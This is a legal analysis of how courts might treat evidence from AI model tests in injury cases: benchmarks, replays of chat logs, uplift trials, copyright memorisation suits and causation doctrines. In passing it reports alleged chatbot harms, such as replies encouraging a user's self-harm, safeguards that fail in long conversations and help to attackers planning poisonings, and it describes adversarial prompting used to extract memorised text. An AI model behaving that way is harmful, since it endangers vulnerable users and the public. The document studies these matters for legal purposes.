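- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what evidence would have overturned it, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them.

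A cross-examiner would ask for most of this anyway. The last item could be especially useful to a plaintiff, because an evaluator who objected before release is a promising witness on what the developer knew.

The published reports that McCaslin and colleagues discuss fall well short. Some describe a model as better than the average human without defining which humans, and others give no human comparison at all. Some developers report results only for a model with its safeguards on, which can hide what it might do for a user who bypasses them. More recent reports supply some of the missing details. For example, Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview gives how many people were in each group of its protocol trial and how many times the model attempted the task alone.

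STREAM has limits as a courtroom standard. It grades how fully a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test could receive the highest score. It has only preliminary guidance on uplift trials, in an appendix, and was not written for replays. An expert on uplift trials would do better to cite the 33 guidelines for randomised AI evaluations described earlier, but an expert on replays has nothing comparable to cite.

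Official bodies have issued broader guidance. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) commits the developers that sign it to rigorous, reproducible evaluations and to enough elicitation to avoid underestimating a model's capabilities. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft practices for automated benchmark tests in early 2026. Neither document covers how a judge should treat a test in an injury case, but an expert who ignored both would have to explain why.

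### Whose acceptance counts

General acceptance is the last *Daubert* factor, and in states that still follow *Frye* it is the whole test. It requires a community of specialists who can judge the method. Singh and Devi (2026), in *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials*, argue that *Frye* is a poor fit for the AI tools that police use, because there is no single professional consensus about them and a model can be popular without being generally accepted. Their argument applies at least as strongly to tests of the models themselves.

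Evaluators of dangerous abilities do not form a settled community. They include machine-learning engineers, biologists and government testers, and they disagree about fundamentals. For example, the Los Alamos researchers reject formal hypothesis tests for uplift studies, while the 33 guidelines require an unusually strict one. Many of the most experienced evaluators also work for developers or need developers' permission to test their models.

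But a judge could instead ask whether the underlying methods are accepted. Medical researchers and economists have accepted randomised trials for decades, and an uplift trial is a randomised trial with an unusual treatment. A replay counts how often a random process produces a result, which is ordinary statistics. On that view, the uplift trial and the simple replay should pass. A benchmark score offered as proof of real-world danger is the least likely to pass, because there is no agreement that benchmark scores predict real-world danger.

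### When the conclusion outruns the study

Expert testimony can satisfy all five factors and still be excluded because it lacks what judges call fit. Testimony fits if it helps to answer a question that is actually in dispute. *Daubert* gives the example of evidence about the phases of the moon, which can help to show whether a night was dark but not whether someone behaved irrationally that night, unless there is also evidence that the moon affects behavior.

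*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) shows how sound research can fail this requirement. Robert Joiner, an electrician who had smoked, developed lung cancer in his thirties. He argued that PCBs, industrial chemicals in the transformer fluid he worked with, had helped bring it on. His experts relied partly on studies in which researchers injected infant mice with huge doses of PCBs. The mice developed a different kind of cancer, and Joiner was an adult with a much smaller exposure.

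The experts also cited four studies of people. The researchers who studied workers at an Italian plant were not willing to conclude that PCBs caused the deaths they observed. A second study found an increase in lung cancer that was not statistically significant, a third did not mention PCBs, and the people in the fourth had been exposed to other carcinogens. The Supreme Court upheld the decision to exclude the testimony, saying that a court may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion.

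The problem with the mouse studies was the conclusion drawn from them, not how they were done. A careful benchmark can fail in the same way if the expert concludes that a model enabled the attack because it answers nine in ten virology questions. The gap between evidence and conclusion is smaller for a replay, as long as the expert says only that the safeguard would probably have prevented the dangerous reply, not that it would have prevented the poisoning.

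There can also be a gap between an uplift trial and the opinion an expert draws from it. A trial of PhD biologists who used a model without safeguards is a poor basis for an opinion about a novice who used the public version. Where courts require a doubled risk for admissibility, as in Texas, they may exclude an uplift trial that found a smaller increase.

Plaintiffs will want to argue that a benchmark result, a replay, an uplift trial and the attacker's search history may together support a conclusion that none of them supports alone. Justice Stevens made a similar point in *Joiner*, where he disagreed with the majority's approach of judging each study separately. A federal appeals court accepted this kind of reasoning in *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products* (2011), a case about whether benzene caused a rare leukaemia. The expert still has to explain how she weighed the evidence, or a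 judge may decide that she has only asserted that it supports her conclusion.

*Joiner* also held that appeals courts should overturn such rulings only for an abuse of discretion. So two trial judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same replay and both be upheld. Until there are more rulings, a lawyer cannot safely assume that one judge will admit a method because another did.

### The test in California state court

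This federal law does not govern the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, because they are in a San Francisco state court. The main authority there is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). Sargon, a small dental implant company that made about $100,000 in profit in its best year, sued the university over a botched clinical trial. Its expert estimated that it had lost hundreds of millions of dollars, reasoning that it was as innovative as the market leaders and so would have grown to rival them.

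In *Sargon*, the Supreme Court of California held that the trial judge was right to exclude the expert. Under that decision, a judge must exclude an expert opinion if it relies on material that an expert could not reasonably use, if that material does not support the reasons given for the opinion, or if the opinion is speculative. The judge should not choose between competing expert opinions or decide which is more persuasive.

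The *Sargon* court quoted *Joiner* on the analytical gap, so the state and federal tests for fit are close. *Sargon* is a particular danger for an expert who testifies about what would have happened otherwise, because Sargon's expert went wrong on that question. A psychiatrist who testifies that the daughter would have recovered and lived a long life if the chatbot had behaved well is making a similar prediction. That prediction will be much less speculative if the daughter had come through earlier crises after somebody told her to phone her mother.

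California applies a second test to new scientific techniques. In *People v. Kelly* (1976), prosecutors used voiceprint analysis to identify a man who had made threatening phone calls. The court required proof that the relevant scientists generally accept the technique, that the witness is a qualified expert, and that the witness followed correct procedures in the case. The only witness on acceptance was a police officer who had built his career on voiceprints, and the court doubted that he could impartially describe what scientists thought. Someone who invents a model evaluation and then testifies that the field accepts it should expect the same doubt. The California Supreme Court kept the *Kelly* test in *People v. Leahy* (1994), which it decided after *Daubert*.

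*Kelly* does not apply to every expert. In *Roberti v. Andy's Termite & Pest Control* (2003), a California appeals court held that it did not govern doctors' opinions that a pesticide had caused a child's autism. It probably would not govern the testimony of the mother's psychiatrist either. A developer might argue that replay is a new technique. The plaintiff's best answer is that running a program again is no more novel than restarting an engine to hear the noise it makes. That argument works for a plain replay but is much weaker for the method with fixed random numbers, which is new and hard for jurors to evaluate themselves.

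Both sets of rules could apply to the lawsuits over the Soelberg deaths, because one estate is suing in federal court and the other in state court in San Francisco. An expert could re-run the same conversations on the same model for both cases and have the testimony admitted in only one.

### Using a developer's own report against it

Even reliable evidence has to satisfy the hearsay rule. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as evidence that the statement is true. Courts normally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it.

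Under Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay when its opponent offers it. For a company, this includes statements by people it authorised to speak and statements its employees made about their work while employed there. The commuter can therefore show jurors the developer's published system card without calling the people who wrote it. She can probably also use an internal message in which an evaluator warned that the model had become good at planning poisonings.

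Courts also usually admit a party's own statement even if it is an opinion or the speaker lacked first-hand knowledge. A developer that published an uplift figure will therefore find it hard to insist that the commuter first prove that the developer's own test was reliable.

Only the opposing party can use this route. OpenAI has responded to the Raine family's lawsuit partly by citing safety tests that the model passed. To prove at trial that those results were correct, OpenAI will need either a witness who can defend them or an exception to the hearsay rule.

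California's version is narrower for employees. Section 1222 of its Evidence Code covers statements by people the company authorised to speak for it on the subject, which includes a system card but may not include a junior engineer's message. The mother could still use the message to show that the company was warned, because that use doesn't depend on whether the warning was correct.

Developers often add a safeguard after an injury and test the model again. Federal Rule 407 stops a plaintiff from using the new safeguard to prove negligence or a defect, but a court may admit it for another purpose, such as showing that the safeguard was feasible if the developer disputes that. California has a similar rule for negligence, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule does not apply to strict product liability. On her strict liability claim, the mother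 could tell the San Francisco jury about a crisis filter that the company added a month after the injury.

### Reports by outsiders and the chat log

A report by an independent tester is hearsay if either side offers it to prove what a model does. Rule 803(8) makes an exception for a public office's factual findings from an investigation that it had legal authority to make, and the Supreme Court held in *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988) that these findings can include opinions and conclusions. A report from NIST might qualify, and so might one from the UK institute, although a developer could dispute its legal authority and its trustworthiness. The exception does not cover reports from private organisations such as METR.

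It is simpler to have an expert rely on the report. Rule 703 allows that if other experts in the field would reasonably do so, but the jury will usually not see the report itself. California has a different rule. Under *People v. Sanchez* (2016), an expert may tell jurors about general background in her field but may not repeat hearsay about the particular case as if it were true. An expert could therefore describe a published uplift trial as background, but the commuter must get the attacker's chat history admitted separately because it is about the case.

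A chatbot's words are not hearsay under current rules, which define a statement as something that a person says or writes. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) describes a proposal by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin to extend the definition to AI. Bellin worries that a police officer could testify that ChatGPT named the culprit. The change should make little difference to a replay, because the commuter's expert offers the chatbot's replies to prove that the chatbot produces them, not that they are true.

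A party that offers a log must also authenticate it. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the log is genuine. A certificate from someone who understands the computer system can replace a live witness, but *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) makes clear that the certificate does not establish that the system's output is reliable.

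The same committee is working on a draft Rule 901(c) for suspected AI forgeries, which would cover faked chats as well as faked videos. The challenger would first need evidence of fabrication, and the party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, expects such disputes to depend on a file's history, which some party usually owns. In a chatbot case, the defendant owns the original log, so a developer that calls the family's screenshots fake should have to produce it.

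### Proposed Rule 707

Federal rulemakers have also tried to write a reliability rule for AI evidence because they are concerned about a gap in Rule 702. A party might offer a program's conclusion through a witness who, in Furman's phrase, merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. Since that witness gives no expert opinion, it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies.

The original proposal for Rule 707 would have applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the same evidence would be expert testimony coming from a person. The judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026, according to the Judicial Conference of the United States' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2025).

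Responses to Rule 707 were mixed. Civil liberties lawyers and the New York City Bar Association said that AI evidence was already appearing without an expert, especially in criminal cases. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered such evidence, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The reporter for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had raised the concern that a judge might have to assess the AI under Rule 707 and then the expert under Rule 702. Testimony for a January hearing, published by the committee (2026), discussed that concern.

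The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026. The draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee told its parent body, which met on 3 and 4 June, that it wanted technology experts to examine the draft in the autumn, and it did not ask to publish this version. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the purpose of that October session as deciding whether the rule is necessary and, if so, how to make it workable.

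Brinsa reports that the committee met in Boston on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes. Bellin's abstract, posted the same day, says that the federal proposal did not survive public comment. That is slightly overstated, because the committee had kept a revised draft for study. The proposal's prospects are still poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already reported in May that the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

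Rule 707, if it took effect, would rarely affect the evidence in a chatbot injury case. An expert who designed or reviewed a benchmark, replay or uplift trial will normally present it to the jury, and Rule 702 already governs that testimony. If she used an AI grader, she must defend it as part of her method. In a replay, the chatbot is also the object being examined, as a failed brake would be, so jurors are not being asked to trust its judgement.

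The rule would apply if a lawyer offered an AI system's conclusion without expert testimony to support it. For example, a paralegal might ask a chatbot to read 10,000 pages of logs and then testify that the chatbot found no encouragement of self-harm. Or an investigator might show jurors what a model answered when asked how it would have treated the daughter. Under the draft, the lawyer would ordinarily need an expert to explain why the system's answer is reliable, and it is hard to see how an expert could do that in the second example.

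The draft's explanatory note could still influence judges deciding under Rule 702. It tells them to ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to those of the case, whether the output can be reproduced, and whether independent evaluators and the opponent have had access. It also says that a process nobody can explain should usually fail, unless an expert can show through validation studies that its error rate is low. Nobody can fully explain why a language model wrote a particular sentence. An expert who has run the conversation 200 times can avoid this difficulty, because her opinion is about how often the model writes such things and does not depend on knowing why.

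## How courts have handled tests of AI models and similar software

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether to admit an uplift trial or a replay in an injury case. The closest rulings come from copyright suits, where experts prompt language models to see whether the models reproduce protected text, and from criminal trials, where prosecutors rely on software that interprets DNA.

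### An AI model as the expert's grader

*In re Mosaic LLM Litigation* is a proposed class action in a San Francisco federal court. Authors are suing the AI company MosaicML and its owner Databricks over models trained on books. MosaicML admits downloading Books3, a large collection of pirated books, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026).

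One of the authors' experts says that a model memorised their works and styles. A court's *Opinion and Order* (2025) in the OpenAI copyright cases describes memorisation as a model's tendency to reproduce long stretches of its training text when given the right prompt. The expert relied on ChatGPT's answers about whether the model had memorised the works, an approach researchers call LLM-as-judge. The tester typically gives the grading model a written definition, the original passage and the other model's output, and asks for a verdict. A grading model can review far more text than a person can.

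The defendants want the judge to exclude the authors' expert witness. They argue that language models have too many limitations to be used for his testing, and that prompting ChatGPT and "parroting" its outputs does not make someone an expert (Mealey's, *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert*, 2026). The authors answer that he knows how language models are trained and used, and that using one for testing is no reason to exclude him (Mealey's, *Authors*, 2026).

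*In re Mosaic LLM Litigation* had no ruling as of 4 December, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows the litigation. Judge Charles Breyer has moved the hearing from 30 October to 18 December.

The defendants' point about limitations would apply to every instrument an expert uses, so what matters is whether the expert checked this one. Suppose a grading model classifies 10,000 outputs, of which 20 contain memorised text. It catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, or about 100. Only about 15 per cent of the outputs it flags would contain memorised text, even though the model seems very accurate.

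The expert can fix that problem for copied text by comparing every flagged output with the book, but he has no original passage that would show whether a paragraph sounds like a particular novelist. His opinion on style, the part that depends most on ChatGPT, is therefore also the hardest to check. At a minimum, he would need people who know the authors' work to grade some of the same outputs.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York trust dispute, an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his damages calculations but could not remember what he had typed or explain how Copilot reached its answers. Using three of the court's computers, the judge asked Copilot to value a $250,000 investment and got three answers between about $948,000 and $951,000. The small differences made the judge doubt a tool that the expert couldn't explain. The court held that evidence generated by AI should go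 through a *Frye* hearing before being admitted.

An expert should treat a grading model with the same care as the model under test, and keep a record of its exact version, the grading prompt and every grade. If the expert used a public chatbot that has since changed, the other side can't repeat the grading.

Some experts have had trouble with AI simply because they didn't proofread its output. *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) describes chatbots giving experts invented references and faulty calculations, with consequences ranging from a mild rebuke to exclusion. In the music publishers' suit against Anthropic, a magistrate judge struck part of a company data scientist's declaration about how many of Claude's chats the parties needed to sample, because Claude had garbled a citation. These proofreading failures are weak evidence of whether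 LLM-as-judge works.

### Prompting a model to reproduce a book

Judge Vince Chhabria relied heavily on tests of Meta's Llama models in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit thirteen authors brought over those models. He explained in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that both sides' experts used adversarial prompting, a method designed to make a model repeat its training data. Meta's expert could not get any Llama model to produce more than 50 tokens from the authors' books. The authors' expert got 50 tokens from the model most prone to repetition in 60 per cent of her tests, but she conceded that it would not reproduce any significant percentage of the books.

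That defeated the authors' argument that people could read their books through Llama instead of buying them. Chhabria noted that Google had won the Google Books copyright case even though users could see snippets totalling 16 per cent of a book.

The prompts in *Kadrey* were nothing like ordinary use, but this helped Meta because, if experts trying hard can extract only a sentence or two, an ordinary user is unlikely to extract more. A developer in an injury case can make the same argument when its model scores low on a test of ability.

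The 50-word limit applies only to the books and methods that the experts tested. Judge Chhabria says in one passage that Llama will not produce more than 50 words of any of the plaintiffs' books, but in another he says only that neither expert thought it could. The second statement could be true even if the experts never tested for longer passages.

Results also vary widely between books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues gave models a short passage and calculated the probability that they would continue it exactly for 50 tokens. For one large Llama model, that probability was at least a half for 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel. For a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff, the figure was 0.13 per cent. An average across many books would have been misleading about either book, as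 an average uplift figure can be about one attacker.

### Whether the prompts resemble real use

In *New York Times v. OpenAI*, the Times attached to its 2023 complaint 100 examples of a ChatGPT model reproducing its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had used "deceptive prompts", as The Verge reported in *OpenAI claims the Times cheated to get ChatGPT to regurgitate articles*, and had needed tens of thousands of attempts.

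The parties were still arguing about this two years later. In March 2026, OpenAI asked for the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). The request seems fair, because an exhibit of successes cannot show how often the method fails.

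OpenAI prefers to count how often its models reproduce text in real conversations. In September 2026 it told the court that it had found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million chat logs, or about one per 830,000 logs (PPC Land, *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*). In the parallel suit by book authors, it said that at most 0.00007 per cent of logs repeated text from their books, usually a few dozen words (MLex, *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims*, 2026).

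The Times's exhibit and OpenAI's count can both be right. The exhibit is evidence that a model had memorised articles, however strange the prompts were. The count is evidence of how often users received memorised text. Even a rate of one in 830,000 would mean about 1,200 reproductions in a billion conversations.

The count is also only as reliable as the sample. In its July sanctions motion, The New York Times (2026) asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs, alleging that the company broke discovery orders and failed to preserve other logs. The 88 million logs from before OpenAI added its filter should be a better guide to the earlier product. Judge Stein has not yet said how much weight any of this evidence deserves.

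In the English case *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the photo agency used its own prompts to show that an image generator produced pictures bearing its watermarks. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith also wanted evidence that real users in the United Kingdom would have received such pictures from each version of the model. She found some trade mark infringement by early versions but rejected the claim for later ones, where she saw no evidence that even one UK user had generated a watermark. Getty's experiments could show that a version was able to produce watermarks, but not that anyone had used it to do so.

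Judges can also lose track of which outputs an expert is talking about. In *Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the music publishers suing Anthropic say Claude copied 499 works in its training and its output. At a hearing last autumn, the judge complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge*. An expert should at least separate replies that testers provoked from those that customers received.

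### Why memorisation is easier to prove than injury

Anyone can check the result of a memorisation test against the original text. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a suit over material used to train a legal search tool, the judge himself compared 2,830 questions from the training data with the publisher's case summaries. He found that 2,243 of the summaries had been copied, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. This was copying into the training data, which is even easier to check than copying by a model. An appeals court ruled against Ross in 2026 but stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, Law360 reported in *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

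A memorisation test usually doesn't need a control group, because a long match almost never happens by chance. Suppose a model that has never seen a book could guess each next token correctly half the time, which is a generous assumption. Its chance of getting 50 in a row would be 0.5^50, or less than one in a quadrillion. A German court reasoned similarly in *GEMA v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had reproduced song lyrics in response to simple requests, and the court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex.

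The rate without exposure is therefore practically zero, so the attributable fraction is close to 1 even if the model repeats the passage only once in a thousand attempts. But some people complete a difficult step without a chatbot, so the commuter needs a good estimate of how many.

If a model's output matches a famous passage from a book, the model has memorised the words. It may not have got them from the defendant's copy, because famous passages also appear in reviews and on fan sites.

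The biggest difference between copyright and injury cases is that copyright plaintiffs may only need to trace the harm as far as the model's output, without proving what a reader would otherwise have thought or done. If they try to prove how the output affected their sales, they face much the same difficulty as an injured person.

In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria thought that AI-generated books could flood the market and reduce sales of human-written ones, and that this argument would often win. He wrote that the right comparison was with a world where developers had not trained their models on copyrighted books, rather than a world without language models. But the thirteen authors who sued had almost no evidence of lost sales, while Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on sales soon after Meta released Llama 3. The authors lost, even though the judge believed that the harm they described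 was likely in general.

Authors in later suits have tried to fill that gap with research on market dilution. OpenAI has moved to strike one such paper and an expert report based on it, according to the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The Mosaic plaintiffs have filed a notice about the same paper.

### Software that interprets DNA

Courts have much more experience with probabilistic genotyping, the use of software to interpret DNA from several people mixed together. The program tries many combinations of genetic profiles and calculates how well each explains the laboratory's measurements. It then reports a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of those measurements if the suspect contributed DNA, divided by their probability if an unknown person did instead. Leading programs use random sampling, so repeated runs give slightly different numbers, as replays can.

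The leading federal decision is *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021). Police found a pistol in the house of a man whose earlier conviction barred him from having one. The gun carried DNA from three people, and a program called STRmix estimated that 7 per cent came from the defendant. The likelihood ratio was 49 million. The trial judge excluded the result as unreliable, but the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that ruling.

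The appeals court first considered testing. Laboratories can mix DNA from known people and check whether STRmix identifies them. On error rates, the court cited a study that checked about 300,000 people known not to be in a mixture. STRmix correctly excluded 99.1 per cent of them, and most of its mistakes had low likelihood ratios, far below 49 million.

More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had covered STRmix by then. The trial judge was troubled that its developers had written many of them, but the appeals court thought it was enough that other scientists had been able to look for mistakes. The appeals court relied on the program's wide use in crime laboratories, including the FBI's, as evidence of acceptance.

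In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), a federal judge in Pennsylvania similarly considered validation studies, error rates and acceptance, and admitted results from TrueAllele, the program at issue in the earlier disputes over source code. The *Gissantaner* approach to peer review is hard to reconcile with *Pickett*, where the New Jersey court let the defence look inside the program partly because the developer had written most of the studies. Cen and colleagues side with *Pickett* because a program can perform differently on new populations and inputs, which makes a developer's old studies a poor substitute for a test on the facts of the case. The *Pickett* approach seems better for AI evaluations, because peer reviewers rarely get to run the model themselves.

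A court may exclude a program's results even when good studies from other laboratories support it. In *People v. Hillary* (2016), a New York judge kept STRmix evidence out of a murder trial because the police laboratory had not validated the program for its own use. In the same year, presidential science advisers found adequate support for using such programs on three-person mixtures only if the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 per cent of the DNA. The defendant in *Gissantaner* supplied far less. Laboratories have since published tests on a much wider range of mixtures, but the history shows that a method can be sound in general and still be untested on the kind of sample in a case.

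AI evaluations share some of the features that persuaded these courts, though not the most important one.

| Feature | DNA software | Replay | Uplift trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known right answer | Yes, in mixtures made from known donors | For the original reply, if the log survives, but not for what a safeguard would have changed | No, since nobody can observe the same person both with and without the model |
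| Fixed version | Laboratories validate the version they use | Yes, if the developer kept the weights and settings | Often not, because new models arrive during the trial |
| Repeated validation | Dozens of studies in many laboratories | None of the method as a whole | A few trials, on different tasks and models |

### What this implies for an injury case

What follows is inference, since none of these courts was deciding whether a chatbot had injured someone.

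A replay of the attacker's conversation should avoid the main objection to the Times's exhibit, because the attacker wrote the prompts rather than the expert. That advantage shrinks if the expert fills in missing parts of the log. Randomness should not be a serious obstacle if the expert runs the conversation often enough to report a stable rate, since courts have accepted randomness in DNA software.

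The lack of validation is a bigger problem, but an expert could partly address it. Suppose the developer once gave a new safeguard to a random half of its users. The expert could replay the other half's conversations with the safeguard switched on, predict the rate of harmful replies, and compare her prediction with the actual rate among users who had the safeguard. This would be the nearest equivalent to testing DNA software on a mixture from known donors. It would not test her opinion about what the attacker would have done next.

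An uplift trial can't be checked against a known answer in this way, and it doesn't need to be, because random assignment makes the comparison fair. But the expert must defend every step of the inference from the trial's volunteers to the attacker. *Getty* and *Hillary* suggest that a judge may ask for evidence about the version, the user and the conditions in the case, however good the published research is.

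Under *Kadrey*, the commuter in particular risks losing before a jury hears her case. If she has a published uplift trial but no chat log, she may lose even if she persuades a judge that chatbots help poisoners in general. The developer could best use the same decision by having skilled testers try much harder than the attacker did to get the disputed step out of the model. If the testers fail, the judge may not need to hear much about uplift.

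She also shouldn't expect a court to be as generous with her expert as the Sixth Circuit was with STRmix. That court treated disputes about the adequacy of testing as generally a matter for cross-examination, which has been harder to defend since Rule 702 was amended in 2023. Legal scholars have also long complained that judges screen experts for civil plaintiffs more strictly than forensic experts for prosecutors.

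## Rules that lower or shift the burden of proving causation

Even with expert evidence, the commuter may be unable to show that the missing safeguard would probably have prevented the harm. She would then normally lose. But American courts have let some plaintiffs win with weaker proof, and European Union rules that apply from 9 December 2026 make it easier for people injured by defective software to do so.

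A plaintiff has two burdens in proving causation. To meet the burden of production, she must offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in her favour, or the judge ends the case. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if jurors think the evidence is evenly balanced. Some doctrines lower the burden of production, and others move the burden of persuasion to the defendant.

### How American courts have relaxed the rules

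A plaintiff who claims that a warning was missing must show that someone would have heeded it, which is largely guesswork. Many courts therefore apply a heeding presumption, under which they assume that people follow adequate warnings unless the defendant offers evidence to the contrary. Ramakrishnan explains that, in practice, this lets a plaintiff reach the jury with fairly weak evidence. A chatbot developer would look for contrary evidence in the chat log. If the user brushed off every suggestion to call a crisis line, it is hard to assume that she would have heeded a warning.

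The San Francisco plaintiffs can't count on this presumption. In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2001), a widow blamed an antidepressant for her husband's suicide and said the manufacturer should have warned his doctor. A federal judge in Los Angeles declined to apply the presumption under California law. She lost because she could not show that a better warning would have changed what the doctor did.

In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital told a woman to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. She developed a rare lung disease and died. Her experts testified that the drug had caused the disease, but it was harder to prove that a normal dose would have been safe. Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, this is enough to support a finding that the negligence caused it. Prescribing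 an overdose is negligent because it can harm the patient, so it is reasonable to suspect the overdose when the patient falls ill.

The Supreme Court of California went further in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that state law required in place of one. Nobody saw what happened. The court shifted the burden of persuasion to the motel, partly because the motel's negligence had deprived the family of evidence, since a lifeguard would have been a witness. A plaintiff could make the same argument against a developer that had a duty to keep logs and did not.

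In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff attributed her tumour to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. Many companies had made DES to the same formula, and she could not identify the one that had supplied her mother. The California Supreme Court allowed her to recover damages from each manufacturer she had sued, in proportion to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made the DES her mother took. A company with 30 per cent of sales would pay 30 per cent of the damages, so over many cases it would pay for roughly the harm it had caused.

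Market-share liability is a poor fit for AI models because they differ in ability and safeguards. It also addresses only which company's product was involved. If a victim knows that a hacker used one of four open-weight models but not which one, the rule might help her with that gap, but it wouldn't help her show that the hacker would have failed without a model.

Ramakrishnan considers asbestos litigation the most important example in practice. Under the ordinary but-for test, many cancer patients would have struggled to recover damages from any manufacturer, because nobody can tell whose fibres started the disease. Courts responded with looser tests, such as California's in *Rutherford*.

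### Why strong proof of negligence may help with causation

Ramakrishnan uses these doctrines to answer Weil's objection that plaintiffs will often be unable to connect a developer's careless act to their injury. He argues that the doctrines reflect a general tendency of many courts to be lenient about causation when a defendant's carelessness is clear, especially if the plaintiff has gathered all the evidence she reasonably could. The third Restatement of Torts describes the same tendency.

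Part of his explanation is procedural. Juries usually return a general verdict, which decides the whole claim without separate findings on breach and causation. A judge who has seen strong evidence of carelessness can therefore let a weak case on causation go to the jury, which will consider both together.

One of his examples is *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962). More than five hours after a sailor was last seen, the ship's captain learned that he was missing and chose not to go back and search. Nobody could show that a search would probably have saved the sailor, but a federal appeals court held the shipowner liable for full damages.

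Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would remove the need for this leniency. Judges might still consider fault without saying so, or dismiss more cases for weak proof of causation.

He applies the argument to a cyberattack on critical infrastructure in which it is unclear from the evidence whether a model enabled the attacker. If the developer left out a safeguard against hacking, a plaintiff could use the reasoning in *Zuchowicz*, because the safeguard was meant to prevent such attacks and one occurred. A judge might then let the case go to a jury without proof that the attacker would have failed.

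The plaintiff would still need evidence that the attacker used this model, because otherwise the same reasoning would implicate every careless developer in every cyberattack. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model.

His other example is a child with an existing mental illness who dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot. The log usually shows which chatbot was involved and what it wrote, so the missing evidence is about what the child would otherwise have done. If the developer knew that its crisis safeguard failed in long conversations and released the chatbot anyway, a judge might leave that question to the jury. The mother's lawyers would want the same treatment.

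*Zuchowicz* is of limited help to the mother. The patient's experts had already testified that the drug caused her disease, and the lenient rule covered only whether the overdose, rather than the drug at its proper dose, caused it. A court might still require the mother to offer expert evidence that the conversations contributed to her daughter's death. The lung disease was also so rare that coincidence was a weak explanation, whereas suicide among people with severe depression is much more common.

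### The case against relaxing the rules

A lenient rule can make a developer pay for deaths that its carelessness did not cause. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of every 100,000 users in crisis die within a year when a chatbot has a proper safeguard, and 120 die when it does not. Leaving out the safeguard was careless and raised the risk, so all 120 families could invoke the reasoning in *Zuchowicz*. But only 20 of the 120 deaths, about 17 per cent, are excess deaths. If every family won in full, the developer would pay for six times the number of excess deaths.

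Under the ordinary rule, it would pay for none of them, because no family could show a probability above one half from these figures alone. That is hardly fair either. (The 17 per cent is also only a lower bound.)

Courts could instead award each family 17 per cent of its damages, which would bring the total close to the excess harm. Many states do something similar in medical cases for patients who lose a chance of recovery, but a California appeals court rejected the idea in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991). Proportional awards would also undercompensate the 20 families who deserve full damages.

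A further objection is that proving serious negligence does not always prove causation. Carelessness depends on how much risk the defendant added and how bad the harm could be, whereas for causation the added risk must be compared with the risk that already existed. If a missing filter raises the chance of a mass poisoning from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent, leaving it out could be grossly careless, because so many people might die. But if a poisoning then happens, there is only about a 9 per cent chance that the filter would have prevented it (0.1 ÷ 1.1), assuming that the filter never makes an attack more likely.

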